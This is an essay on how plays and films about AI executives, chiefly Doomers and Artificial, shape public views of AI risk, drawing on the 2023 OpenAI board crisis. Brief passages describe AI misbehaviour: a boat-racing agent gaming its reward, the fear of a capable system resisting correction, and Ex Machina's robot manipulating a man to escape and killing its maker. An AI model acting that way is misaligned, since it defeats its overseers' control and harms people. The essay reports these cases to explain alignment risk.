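# How plays, films and documentaries about AI leaders shape public understanding of AI risk

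## Who is portrayed, what AI risk means, and how a story can change beliefs

In the mid-2020s, playwrights and film-makers began turning the people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies into characters. The play *Doomers* and the feature film *Artificial* both draw on five days in November 2023 when the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Artificial* is a docudrama, a scripted and acted work that presents real events with some invented dialogue and scenes. *The AI Doc*, *The Thinking Game* and *Ghost in the Machine* are documentaries about AI and its makers. In *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, a director interviews a computer-generated copy of Altman.

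Such works can reach people who know the products but have never heard of the executives. In spring 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, chose a jury for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, the jury pool knew Musk well, but fewer knew who Altman was, even if they were familiar with ChatGPT. For people who know ChatGPT but not Altman, a film may be their first account of who he is and what could go wrong with the technology he sells.

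AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, through systems that act against their makers' intentions, or through the way companies and governments develop and use AI across society. Most of the plays and films present it through personality-centred narratives, which explain events mainly by the character, motives and choices of a few individuals. What audiences can learn about AI risk from these narratives is less clear than it seems, because some of the risk has little to do with anyone's character.

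### The people

Six men turn up most often:

- Sam Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI since 2019, apart from those five days, and earlier ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups.
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return, and later started a company called Safe Superintelligence.
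- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.
- Dario Amodei left a senior research post at OpenAI to co-found a competitor, Anthropic, which he runs.
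- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, left its board in 2018, and now controls a rival developer, xAI.

All six have publicly warned of grave harm from AI, and all except Hinton run organisations that build it. This gives dramatists rich material, but it can easily turn a work about risk into one about sincerity, with the audience focused on whether the man means what he says. News coverage shifts its focus in the same way. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight in the Oakland courtroom as being over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

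### Misuse, failed alignment and structural risk

Misuse is the easiest kind of AI risk to film because it has a culprit. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a computer-generated clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The software worked as designed, and someone chose to use it to deceive people.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, and attempts to solve it can fail without anyone being at fault. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that high scores would go with winning. The program instead steered its boat in circles around a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, and it scored higher than human players even though the boat kept catching fire and never finished the race.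 Nobody at OpenAI wanted that result, and more honest managers would have got the same one. The larger fear is that a far more capable system will pursue a mistaken goal in the real world and resist correction. In a 2022 survey cited by The New Atlantis, the median expert estimated a 10 percent chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In May 2023, Altman signed a one-line statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

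Structural risk comes from incentives, competition, law and institutions, and would remain if the people in charge were replaced. OpenAI is an example. Axios reported that Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Investors who provide that much money expect products. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the same jury that she had watched the company move from research towards commercial products. She said managers told her at the end of 2024 that they would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI and how to reduce them. On cross-examination, she said that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but the mission did not necessarily need it. Whichever of them is right, a more candid chief executive would still have had to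 pay for computing power.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in *The Economist* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They also accuse Altman personally of deceiving them. The structural criticism and the personal accusation are compatible, but they call for different remedies, and a scriptwriter will find the accusation much easier to stage.

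Sutskever said under oath that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or exceed people at most tasks, will most likely be someone very good at handling power. He said that choosing among the candidates would resemble choosing among politicians, and he thought a saint would find it very hard to reach that position. If he is right, the field's contests for power help to select the kind of person who leads it, and a study of one leader's character leaves out that selection.

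### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's board in control. By late 2023 the board had six members. They were Altman, Sutskever, the company's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors who held no shares in the company: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year.

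The board voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call at Sutskever's request, where the directors told him they had fired him. In the public announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

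The directors who fired Sam Altman mostly kept quiet about their reasons, so other people explained the firing with stories. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) collected several of them a day later. The investor Ron Conway called the firing a board coup unequalled since Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. A leading early theory blamed a conflict between "accelerationists", who wanted to build and sell AI quickly, and "doomers", who feared it. McCauley later testified that directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Within about a day of the announcement, people were already describing the affair in terms of a wronged founder and a philosophical feud.

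Over the weekend, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within thirty minutes. They also told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. During the same days, the directors talked with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

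By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised them all jobs in a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they all resign, according to the text reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever signed the letter even though he sat on the board. On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

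### What has come out since

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired. The firm's lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. They found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, and that they had told the investigators so.

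Toner gave details on a podcast two months later. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and at times lied to it outright, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time of the release, has since testified that directors voiced "extreme concern" that it had happened without any communication to them. Her account supports Toner's, though Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. Board members also found out that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million. He said he did not benefit from it.

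Two books followed in May 2025, *The Optimist* by Keach Hagey and *Empire of AI* by Karen Hao. Transformer's *Book Review* describes how they changed the accepted account. Hagey reports that the move against Altman started with Murati and Sutskever, two of his senior colleagues, who brought the board complaints about his management and honesty. Many people had assumed that outside directors with strong views on AI safety led it. The reviewer adds that Hao corroborates nearly all of Hagey's account. Both journalists were writing about the same small circle and may well have relied on some of the same people, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

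Sutskever then answered questions under oath on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers a 52-page memo that he wrote at the independent directors' request and sent them by disappearing email. The memo opens with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said he fully believed her, so it did not occur to him to check her accounts with several of the people they concerned. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened to be the case after the departures earlier in 2023.

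Most of the main figures testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes Murati describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever said he changed sides to try to save the company. Altman told the jury he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

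### What remains disputed

No court has decided whether Altman deceived his board. Musk's lawsuit made a different claim, that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors found after two hours that he had filed it too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the jury had avoided the case's central questions by ruling on its timing.

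The role that safety played is also contested. WilmerHale's lawyers ruled it out as the board's reason, and Toner has denied that a technical breakthrough frightened the directors. Yet one of the charges in Sutskever's memo concerns a safety procedure. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release, and that she did not believe him, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever conceded in 2025 that he never really knew whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. These accounts are consistent if the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. A script in which the board discovers a dangerous machine contradicts both Toner and WilmerHale, but it would also be wrong to leave safety out altogether.

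Accounts also differ on how far Altman's removal was planned. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had considered removal for that long, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. His account is closer to a grievance he acted on when he had the chance than to the plot the Reuters version describes. Few of the witnesses are disinterested. Murati, Sutskever and Musk all started their own AI companies. Sutskever also holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees.

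### How a story can change a belief

Researchers who study media effects have described several ways a story can shape beliefs, and a film about an AI executive can do so in more than one way at once.

Transportation is a viewer's absorption in a story, and it tends to make the viewer less inclined to argue with what the story implies. Following a plot takes attention and feeling, and the viewer has to turn away from the plot to raise an objection. For example, someone desperate to know whether the board will back down does not stop to ask whether the machine in the story could exist.

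Cultivation is the slow shaping of beliefs, over years, by repeated exposure to similar stories. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how heavy television viewing might affect how people see the world, and later researchers applied it to particular genres, including science fiction. A person who has watched thirty films about rebellious robots may look for danger in a robot and miss it in a program that screens job applicants. A decade of films about brilliant, untrustworthy founders might also shape viewers' beliefs in this way, though a single film would have little such effect.

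A story can frame an issue episodically, through a particular person or event, or thematically, through general conditions, causes and trends. A scene in which one executive buries a bad test result is episodic, and a sequence on why competing companies shorten their tests is thematic. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who drew the distinction, linked episodic framing to a tendency to hold individuals responsible for social problems.

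Viewers form one-sided bonds with people on screen, and these can last after the story ends. Their liking or distrust of a person may also carry over to whatever that person stands for. For example, after watching a film about a modest, likeable scientist, a viewer may give his company the benefit of the doubt when it next appears in the news.

A story centred on a personality is almost by definition episodic, and it invites the audience to become attached to the lead or to dislike them. Whether it also transports the audience depends on how good it is. Experiments that test these effects with actual films give mixed results, partly because researchers measure different things.

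### Awareness, understanding, worry and policy support

Saying that a film "changed how people see AI" can mean that it changed any of four things. Awareness is having heard of a person, an event or a problem. Factual understanding is being able to say correctly what the problem is and how it arises. Worry is a feeling about how bad things are or may become. Support for a policy means favoring a particular measure, such as compulsory outside testing of new AI models.

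The Oakland trial produced a lot of awareness and worry without much sign of the other two. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that a text Murati sent Altman during his brief ouster, "Sam this is very bad", became the source of countless internet jokes. People who laughed at the jokes learned Altman's name and picked up a mood, but not what a nonprofit board is for. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that the public's view of AI was already quite negative and seemed to be getting worse. Her remark describes people's attitudes, not whether they had come to understand more.

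Marta, a hypothetical viewer, is a dental nurse who uses a chatbot to draft emails. Before she sees a docudrama about an AI company, a researcher asks her some questions. She has not heard of the company's chief executive. She rates her worry about AI at three out of ten. Asked why an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, she guesses that somebody bad must have programmed it. She has no opinion on outside testing of AI systems.

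In the film's best scene, a scientist brings the chief executive a folder and tells him that the new model frightens her. He smiles, compliments her, and puts the folder in a drawer, and the music stops. Marta thinks about the drawer all the way home.

The researcher repeats the questions the next morning. Marta now knows the chief executive's name, and her worry has risen from three to eight. When the researcher asks why an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, she says the people in charge are liars. She is more confident than before but no closer to the right answer, because the film never showed what was in the folder. Watching the boat circle its lagoon for half a minute would have taught her more about alignment, though it might not have frightened her at all. She still has no opinion on outside testing, which nobody in the film mentioned, but she would like someone to fire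 the chief executive.

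## Doomers and other composite AI leaders

On the night OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the New York playwright Matthew Gasda was performing in a play called *Zoomers*. Someone joked that he should write one called *Doomers*, and he did, as he recalls in The Spectator's *Doomers looks at what AI means for the future*. The play opened in New York in early 2025, moved to San Francisco in March and reached London in September. It was probably the first dramatisation of the dismissal.

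The play takes place over about a day at MindMesh, a fictional AI company. In the first act, the chief executive, Seth, has just lost his job. He and four colleagues sit among the remains of takeaway meals and plan how to get it back. In the second act, five other actors play the board's side in another room, as messages arrive about the public's bad reaction to the news. The two groups never meet. After the opening night in San Francisco, Gasda told the audience that the play was "our version of 'Hamlet' and 'Macbeth'", with technologists as the kings and queens, according to Local News Matters' *Doomers realistically recreates drama when Sam Altman was ousted from OpenAI* (2025).

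*Doomers* centres on personalities because it is about who runs an AI company. But Gasda gives half the play to the board, so the audience at least hears from the people who removed the CEO.

### The ten characters

| Character | Position in the play | Closest real person |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Dismissed chief executive | Sam Altman |
| Myra | Executive who keeps the company running | Mira Murati |
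| Jeff | Lead engineer | Greg Brockman by position, Elon Musk by manner |
| Alina | Chief safety officer | None |
| Sanjay | Lawyer | None |
| Harriet | Director | Probably Helen Toner |
| Charlie | Director | Probably Adam D'Angelo |
| Eli | Director | Probably Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Richard | Investor who observes the board | None |
| Mei | 25-year-old start-up founder | None |

Kulp (2025), in *Sam Altman's brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic*, recognised versions of Murati, D'Angelo and Helen Toner among the characters in *Doomers*. He also recognised a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and who never sat on OpenAI's board. Kulp did not say which character was which, but the names suggest that Eli is Yudkowsky and Harriet is Toner. Gasda told him that the real directors were "quite opaque" and that he wanted to widen the range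 of people in the room because he was writing a comedy.

Jeff, the lead engineer, is a composite character, invented from the traits and actions of several real people. He loses his post along with Seth, much as Brockman lost his chairmanship, but BroadwayWorld's *DOOMERS, Rose Lipman Building* (2025) describes him as "Musk-esque". Alina, Richard and Mei are closer to types: the company's conscience, the cynic and the young person.

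Two of Gasda's choices change the story in ways a newcomer could not detect. Myra takes Seth's side and soothes his ego, but the real Murati helped build the case against Altman, although the public learned this only after the play had opened. Richard, an investor, sits in on the board's meeting, but no outside investor sat with the real board, and Microsoft got an observer's seat only after Altman's return. Richard's presence hides the board's independence from investors, which is one of the most useful facts for understanding why the dismissal happened and why it failed.

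### What they argue about

Seth's colleagues agree on what could go right and what could go wrong. Local News Matters lists their hopes as abundance and an end to poverty, hunger and disease. Their fears include terrorists with biological weapons, mass unemployment, and humans ending up as pets. They disagree about whether even a small chance of losing everything outweighs a large chance of a great gain. When Alina asks why they should build AGI, Seth answers, "because it will be awesome". A newcomer can follow this disagreement without help, but it is hard to settle because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chances.

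Alina has also read transcripts of MindMesh engineers' conversations and found disturbing messages in them. Seth tells the team that these are bugs, which programmers will fix, but Alina thinks they are basic features of the system.

Her claim is close to the heart of the alignment problem. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by finding the faulty code and rewriting it. But developers make a language model by training it on huge amounts of text and then adjusting it, so when it produces something disturbing, there may be no faulty line to correct. More training might remove the behaviour or only make it harder to see. Viewers who know this will see that Alina has raised a serious objection, but others will see an anxious woman contradicting a confident man, and her long speech about her nightmares makes that reading more likely. Still, unlike the scientist in Marta's film, she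 tells her colleagues roughly what is in the folder.

The third argument is that stopping achieves nothing, because Russia and China will carry on if Western companies stop. Monaghan (2025), in *Doomers records our AI angst*, counted this among the familiar "contours and cul-de-sacs" of the AI debate, along with comparisons to the discovery of fire. It is the easiest of the three for newcomers to follow, because they will know it from the nuclear arms race. It is also an argument about structural risk, since replacing Seth would not end the competition. Gasda himself described this risk more plainly in The Spectator than in any of the dialogue the critics reported. He wrote that the leaders may even believe what they say about caution, but that the industry is "driven by fierce, uncontrolled competition" and lacks meaningful legislation.

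The characters also trade much stranger arguments. Kulp mentions the probability that aliens are guarding the planet and will step in to stop a nuclear war, and the probability that an AI will kill itself if it becomes too clever. Gasda told Waite (2025), in *Dimes Square playwright Matthew Gasda's latest play explores a crisis in AI*, that the play's most arcane scenarios came straight from a three-hour conversation with people from big AI companies. The scenarios are funny and true to their source, but a newcomer cannot tell which ones researchers take seriously and which are idle talk.

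### Insiders and newcomers

Gasda said he was writing for both groups. "I want people who don't think about it to start thinking about it," he said in eNCA's *New play takes on OpenAI drama and AI's existential questions*. He had held several readings with AI professionals to check that the dialogue was accurate.

The most direct evidence of how newcomers respond to the play comes from one London critic, who had a limited understanding of AI and hoped to learn something. Youngish Perspective's *Doomers* (2025) praised the acting and the "incredibly tight dialogue", but the critic struggled to follow the first act, and looked around and realised that "this play was not made for people like me". This is only one person's account, but two admirers of the San Francisco production also thought prior knowledge would help. Kruger (2025), in *West Coast Premiere of 'Doomers' by Matthew Gasda at Pallas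 Gallery*, wrote that viewers familiar with the issues would follow everything more easily, and promised the rest "a thrilling ride". Waldron (2025), in *Doomers*, found the first act exhilarating and the second harder to follow, and said that people who knew the basics of AI or of Altman's firing would catch more of the repartee.

The New York Times critic was much harsher, complaining in *Doomers Review* (2025) that the play seems to assume an audience that is "invested from the get-go". The critic added that the ethical arguments would feel stale to anyone who had followed the subject, and were not credible as things such people would say to one another. If both this critic and the one from A Youngish Perspective are right, Gasda's arguments are too familiar for insiders and too compressed for everyone else.

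At the interval, the founder of another AI company told a reporter for The Information who was sitting next to him that some people would take the play for a caricature, "But this is actually how these people talk!" He is in a better position than a theatre critic to judge whether the dialogue is credible. His remark also helps explain why outsiders got lost, because people who have shared an assumption for years do not stop to explain it to each other.

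Gasda held two early readings in San Francisco, and the two groups of insiders reacted very differently to the same script. One reading was for what he called the "EA, rationalist, progressive" crowd. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The other reading was for libertarians on the right, who tend to want faster AI development. The libertarians were rowdy, while the first group "didn't laugh and didn't drink", perhaps because they feared AI too much to enjoy jokes about it.

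A newcomer would probably leave *Doomers* knowing that a board once fired the head of an AI company and that some of the people building AI are afraid of it, but it is doubtful that they would know why. A reviewer for PULP's *Sydney Fringe Festival*, who liked the play, thought the characters "just want to be the most important person in the room". That is a fair reading of a comedy about power, but it explains little about alignment. Nobody seems to have surveyed the play's audiences, so we can only guess at their reactions from a handful of critics.

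### Two chatbots in the programme

The programme for *Doomers* credits two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as dramaturgs. A dramaturg researches a play's subject and advises on the script. The production's publicist told the New York Times critic that the credit was "a tongue-in-cheek joke", and that Gasda had only asked the chatbots questions to understand the technology.

Gasda told Kulp that he had used the chatbots for background questions and to come up with names. Near the end of the play, a character asks the MindMesh system for an allegory of itself, and it compares itself to the gardener of Babylon. Claude generated that answer, which makes up a large part of an important monologue. So the credit was more than a joke, although humans still wrote nearly all of the play. The speech is the only part of *Doomers* in which the audience hears from a real AI system instead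 of an invented person, but the credit doesn't identify which speech it is.

### Why writers use composites

Jesse Armstrong, who created the television series *Succession*, departed further from real events in *Mountainhead*, an HBO film first shown on 31 May 2025. Four rich friends meet at a mountain house in Utah. Venis, the richest man in the world, has just released tools on his social network that let anyone make convincing fake videos. According to Portside's *HBO's 'Mountainhead,' From the Creator of 'Succession,' a Delicious Satire*, people use the tools to make videos of their enemies committing rape or desecrating holy sites, and violence spreads around the world. Jeff, a competitor, has software that can tell real videos from fake ones. The friends discuss taking over a few failing countries and then the United States, instead of stopping the disaster.

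Armstrong told Chow in *The Real Life Tech Execs That Inspired Jesse Armstrong's Mountainhead* that his characters were "Frankenstein monsters with limbs sewn together". Chow tried to identify the real people behind them. Venis has Musk's wealth and longing for space, and a social network like Mark Zuckerberg's. He argues, like Altman, that the public should get new tools quickly and adapt to them. Randall, the oldest, resembles the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, with some of the moral arithmetic of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. Chow compares Jeff, who has a conscience but gives it up for gain, to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

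Writers use composite characters partly because the real industry has dozens of leading figures with long histories, and an audience can keep track of about four of them in an evening. Armstrong told Pickard (2025), in *Peak TV*, that he could not get the voice of technology podcasts out of his head. He began with one voice of "tremendous confidence" and divided it among four points of view.

Composites also let writers invent things they could not easily have attributed to real people. Few people know what was said in OpenAI's private meetings in November 2023, and those who do disagree. Gasda could imagine those meetings with a magic-mushroom enthusiast and a cynic who thinks AI will only ever be good for pornography. Armstrong could have his billionaires use philosophy to justify a murder.

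Defamation law is another likely reason for using composite characters. In the United States, someone who sues over a fictional character has to show that people would reasonably take the character for them. A public figure must also show that the writer knew the damaging claim was false or did not care whether it was. Combining several people makes the character harder to identify with any one of them, but it does not fully protect the writer. In 1979 a California appeal court upheld an award to a psychologist who recognised himself in a novel, although the novelist had changed his name and appearance. In interviews, Gasda and Armstrong both talked about craft and not about lawyers, but Armstrong declined to answer Chow's specific questions about who had inspired whom.

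### What composites cost

Viewers cannot tell which parts of a composite come from the record. Armstrong told Chow that, for people who know the area well, the film is "a little bit of a fun house mirror", and that matching the limbs to their owners makes a good parlour game. People who do not know the area cannot play. They may not even follow the conversation. Four days after the premiere, Fortune published a guide to the characters' vocabulary, MacLellan (2025), in *From 'chunky numbers' to 'Decel'*. (A "decel" is someone who wants AI development to slow down.)

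Even critics can confuse the play's events with the public record. OpenAI's directors publicly cited Altman's lack of candour, but Waldron wrote that they had fired him over a lack of guardrails and charges of abusive behaviour. Monaghan wrote that Seth lost his job for abusive behaviour and recklessness about safety, and that OpenAI had removed Altman "on the same grounds". Both may have got this from news coverage, which had carried similar allegations, rather than from Gasda's play. But seeing the play did not correct their mistake, and ordinary theatregoers are unlikely to be more accurate.

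A composite character can also lead viewers to blame one real person for another's faults. Jeff's betrayal of his principles works well as drama. Chow connects it to Hassabis, who got Google to agree in 2014 not to use his technology for military purposes, a clause that has since disappeared. He also connects it to Amodei, who left OpenAI over safety and now runs a company that critics accuse of feeding the same race. A fair-minded person could excuse one man and blame the other, because their histories are separate. A viewer who has merged them in Jeff gets only a general impression of hypocrisy, with no way to check it. When a film uses real names, as *Artificial* does, the viewer can at least look up what the person did.

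Composite characters can show what AI leaders have in common. If four men with different temperaments all make excuses for the same product, the audience may suspect that the problem is not one man's temperament. *Mountainhead* partly achieves this. Its disaster is a clear case of misuse, since the tools do what their users ask, but it happens because a company released them without safeguards and no government can make the company stop. Critics mostly focused on the men. The reviewer for UnHerd called them "four assholes caught in a pissing contest". TIME's *With Mountainhead, the Creator of Succession Targets a Group That's Beyond Satire* made the more useful criticism that Armstrong had less than two hours to introduce people whose actions change the world, while *Succession* had more than three seasons to make such actions comprehensible.

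### Employees instead of the head

Matthew Libby's play *Data*, which ran off-Broadway in early 2026, centres on a programmer rather than a chief executive. The programmer, Maneesh, works at a company resembling Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services and immigration authorities. He has written an algorithm that makes frighteningly accurate predictions, and his employer draws him into a secret bid to build a database for the Department of Homeland Security that would track immigrants.

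Goldberg (2026) reports in *Play probes dangers of confidence in 'our' AI tools* that Libby studied cognitive science at Stanford and was heartbroken when Palantir turned him down for an internship. He later read a news story about the company's role in deportations and wondered what he would have done if he had worked there.

In Libby's play *Data*, the manager, Alex, talks like Palantir's real head, Alex Karp, and makes the same argument about competitors that comes up in *Doomers*. He says that China already exports tools of social control and warns, "If we stop innovating? We lose our lead." Here, though, he uses the argument to persuade a particular employee to work on a particular contract. A viewer can see how fear of a foreign government becomes a reason to build surveillance at home, and that the contract would still be on offer if Alex resigned. That makes *Data* a better introduction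 to structural risk than *Doomers* or *Mountainhead*, even though its story still depends on one man's conscience.

Maneesh's colleague Riley laments that she makes the world worse every day, and some critics found her conscience hard to believe. A New York magazine reviewer, quoted by Goldberg, asked who gets so far at work without having justified the consequences long ago. Goldberg had wondered the same thing until two researchers, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI, publicly resigned within days of each other. Their resignations show that such people exist, but two cases are little evidence about the thousands who stay. Goldberg found the play most interesting on those who stay, and Libby attributed their choice to the industry's "air of inevitability", the belief that the technology is coming anyway, so you might as well be the one to build it.

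### A century of AI scientists on film

*Data* is unusual in covering more than the person in charge. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney measured how films from 1920 to 2020 portrayed the creators of AI. They began with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142. Of these, 86 showed or mentioned at least one person or organisation that made the AI, for a total of 116 makers.

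They then recorded each maker's gender and other traits, such as whether the film presented the maker as a genius. They counted 107 of the makers as male: 88 men, 10 male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and 9 corporations led by men. The other nine, or 8 percent, were seven women, a female alien and a company run by a female emoji. The first woman to create an AI in the films was Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997). Women made up about 22 percent of real AI professionals, according to a figure the researchers cite. Nine female makers are too few to make the 8 percent figure precise, but no plausible recount would raise it to 22 percent.

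The researchers classed 38 of the 116 makers as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. Classing a character as a genius takes more judgement than recording a gender. About two-thirds of the makers were not classed as geniuses, so the lone genius is a recurring figure but not a universal one. Corporations made the AI in 32 of the 86 films, but 22 of those films still identified a scientist in charge. Only ten showed AI as a company's product with no scientist in charge, which is closest to how companies build it now.

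The study is about gender and careers, and it did not test what viewers believed. It is useful here because it records what they had already seen before any of the recent plays and films came out, which is what matters for cultivation. Four of the ten characters in *Doomers* are women, which departs from the pattern, but the roles still follow it in part, with Seth as the visionary, Myra as the mediator and Alina as the one with a heart. Films may also influence how real leaders present themselves. In a University of Cambridge news article, Cave said that Musk and others had "deliberately cultivated 'genius' personas" modelled on characters such as Iron Man. If so, a dramatist who copies Musk's manner may be indirectly copying an older film.

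One of the study's main examples is *Ex Machina* (2014), written and directed by Alex Garland. Nathan Bateman, the founder of a search-engine company, lives in a house reachable only by helicopter. There he builds female robots, abuses them, and trains them on data his company took illegally. He brings in a young employee, Caleb, to judge whether the newest robot, Ava, has a mind.

*Ex Machina* illustrates failed alignment well. Nathan's real test is whether Ava can use Caleb to escape. Ava passes by winning Caleb's sympathy, then kills Nathan with another robot's help, locks Caleb in and leaves. Nathan had set escape as the goal and assumed he would still be in control when Ava achieved it, the same mistake as in the boat-race example but with a more capable AI. But Garland also makes Nathan a drunk and a bully, so viewers can easily conclude that a nicer man would have been safe. Nathan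 has no board to dismiss him, no investors to satisfy and no competitor close behind, so the audience never sees what a decent person in his position would do under those pressures.

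## Artificial, the feature film about Sam Altman and OpenAI

*Artificial* portrays a real head of an AI company, Sam Altman. He faces a board that can dismiss him and a race to win, two pressures that *Ex Machina* leaves out. Luca Guadagnino, who directed *Call Me by Your Name*, made the film for about $40 million, with Andrew Garfield as Altman. Simon Rich, a humorist who used to write for *Saturday Night Live*, wrote the script. He told the audience at the premiere that he had worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers, according to Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*.

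*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and opens in American cinemas on 25 December. Neon, its distributor, has since released an official trailer, as Karlston reported in *'Artificial' Trailer* (2026) on 18 November. By early December only festival and test audiences had seen the whole film, so nobody could yet measure its effect on the public. Outsiders know about its content from critics, trailers, interviews and a few people who have read the script.

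### From Toronto to the boardroom

The story opens in 2003, when Ilya Sutskever, a 17-year-old student played by Yura Borisov, barges into Geoffrey Hinton's classroom in Toronto and asks to work with him on AI. Hinton (Mark Rylance) turns him down, but Sutskever returns moments later and draws the oversights in Hinton's research on the board. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) describes what happens next. In 2012 the two men auction their invention and end up at Google, where an executive called John cannot see how the company would make money from AI. Altman and his friend Elon Musk do see how AI could make money, and before the end of 2015 Sutskever leaves Hinton and founds OpenAI with them. Dario Amodei joins a few months later.

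Altman then pushes OpenAI to grow at the expense of its ideals, and Sutskever has to stand up to Altman, his loudest supporter, as Monica Castillo describes in The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*. The film reaches its climax in November 2023, when the board tries to remove Altman and he campaigns to return.

*Doomers* covers about a day, after the company has already broken apart. Guadagnino and Rich's film covers twenty years, so it can show researchers moving from a university to a large company and then to a start-up. A viewer may notice that the research needed a rich sponsor at every stage, starting long before Altman ran anything. But the script gives each move a personal cause. Sutskever, for example, leaves Google because he feels unappreciated and Altman charms him.

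Critics agree that Garfield's Altman is charming. *The Reviews Are In* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that TheWrap's reviewer called him a "master of seduction in all respects" and that the Financial Times noted how he repeatedly wins over believers and sceptics. Even Olga Artemyeva, who disliked the film, wrote in ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) that "you can't help but wish for him to love you". The performance could help viewers understand what written accounts struggle to convey, which is why nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave with a man whom the board had just accused of lacking candour. But charm was only part of the reason, because employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale.

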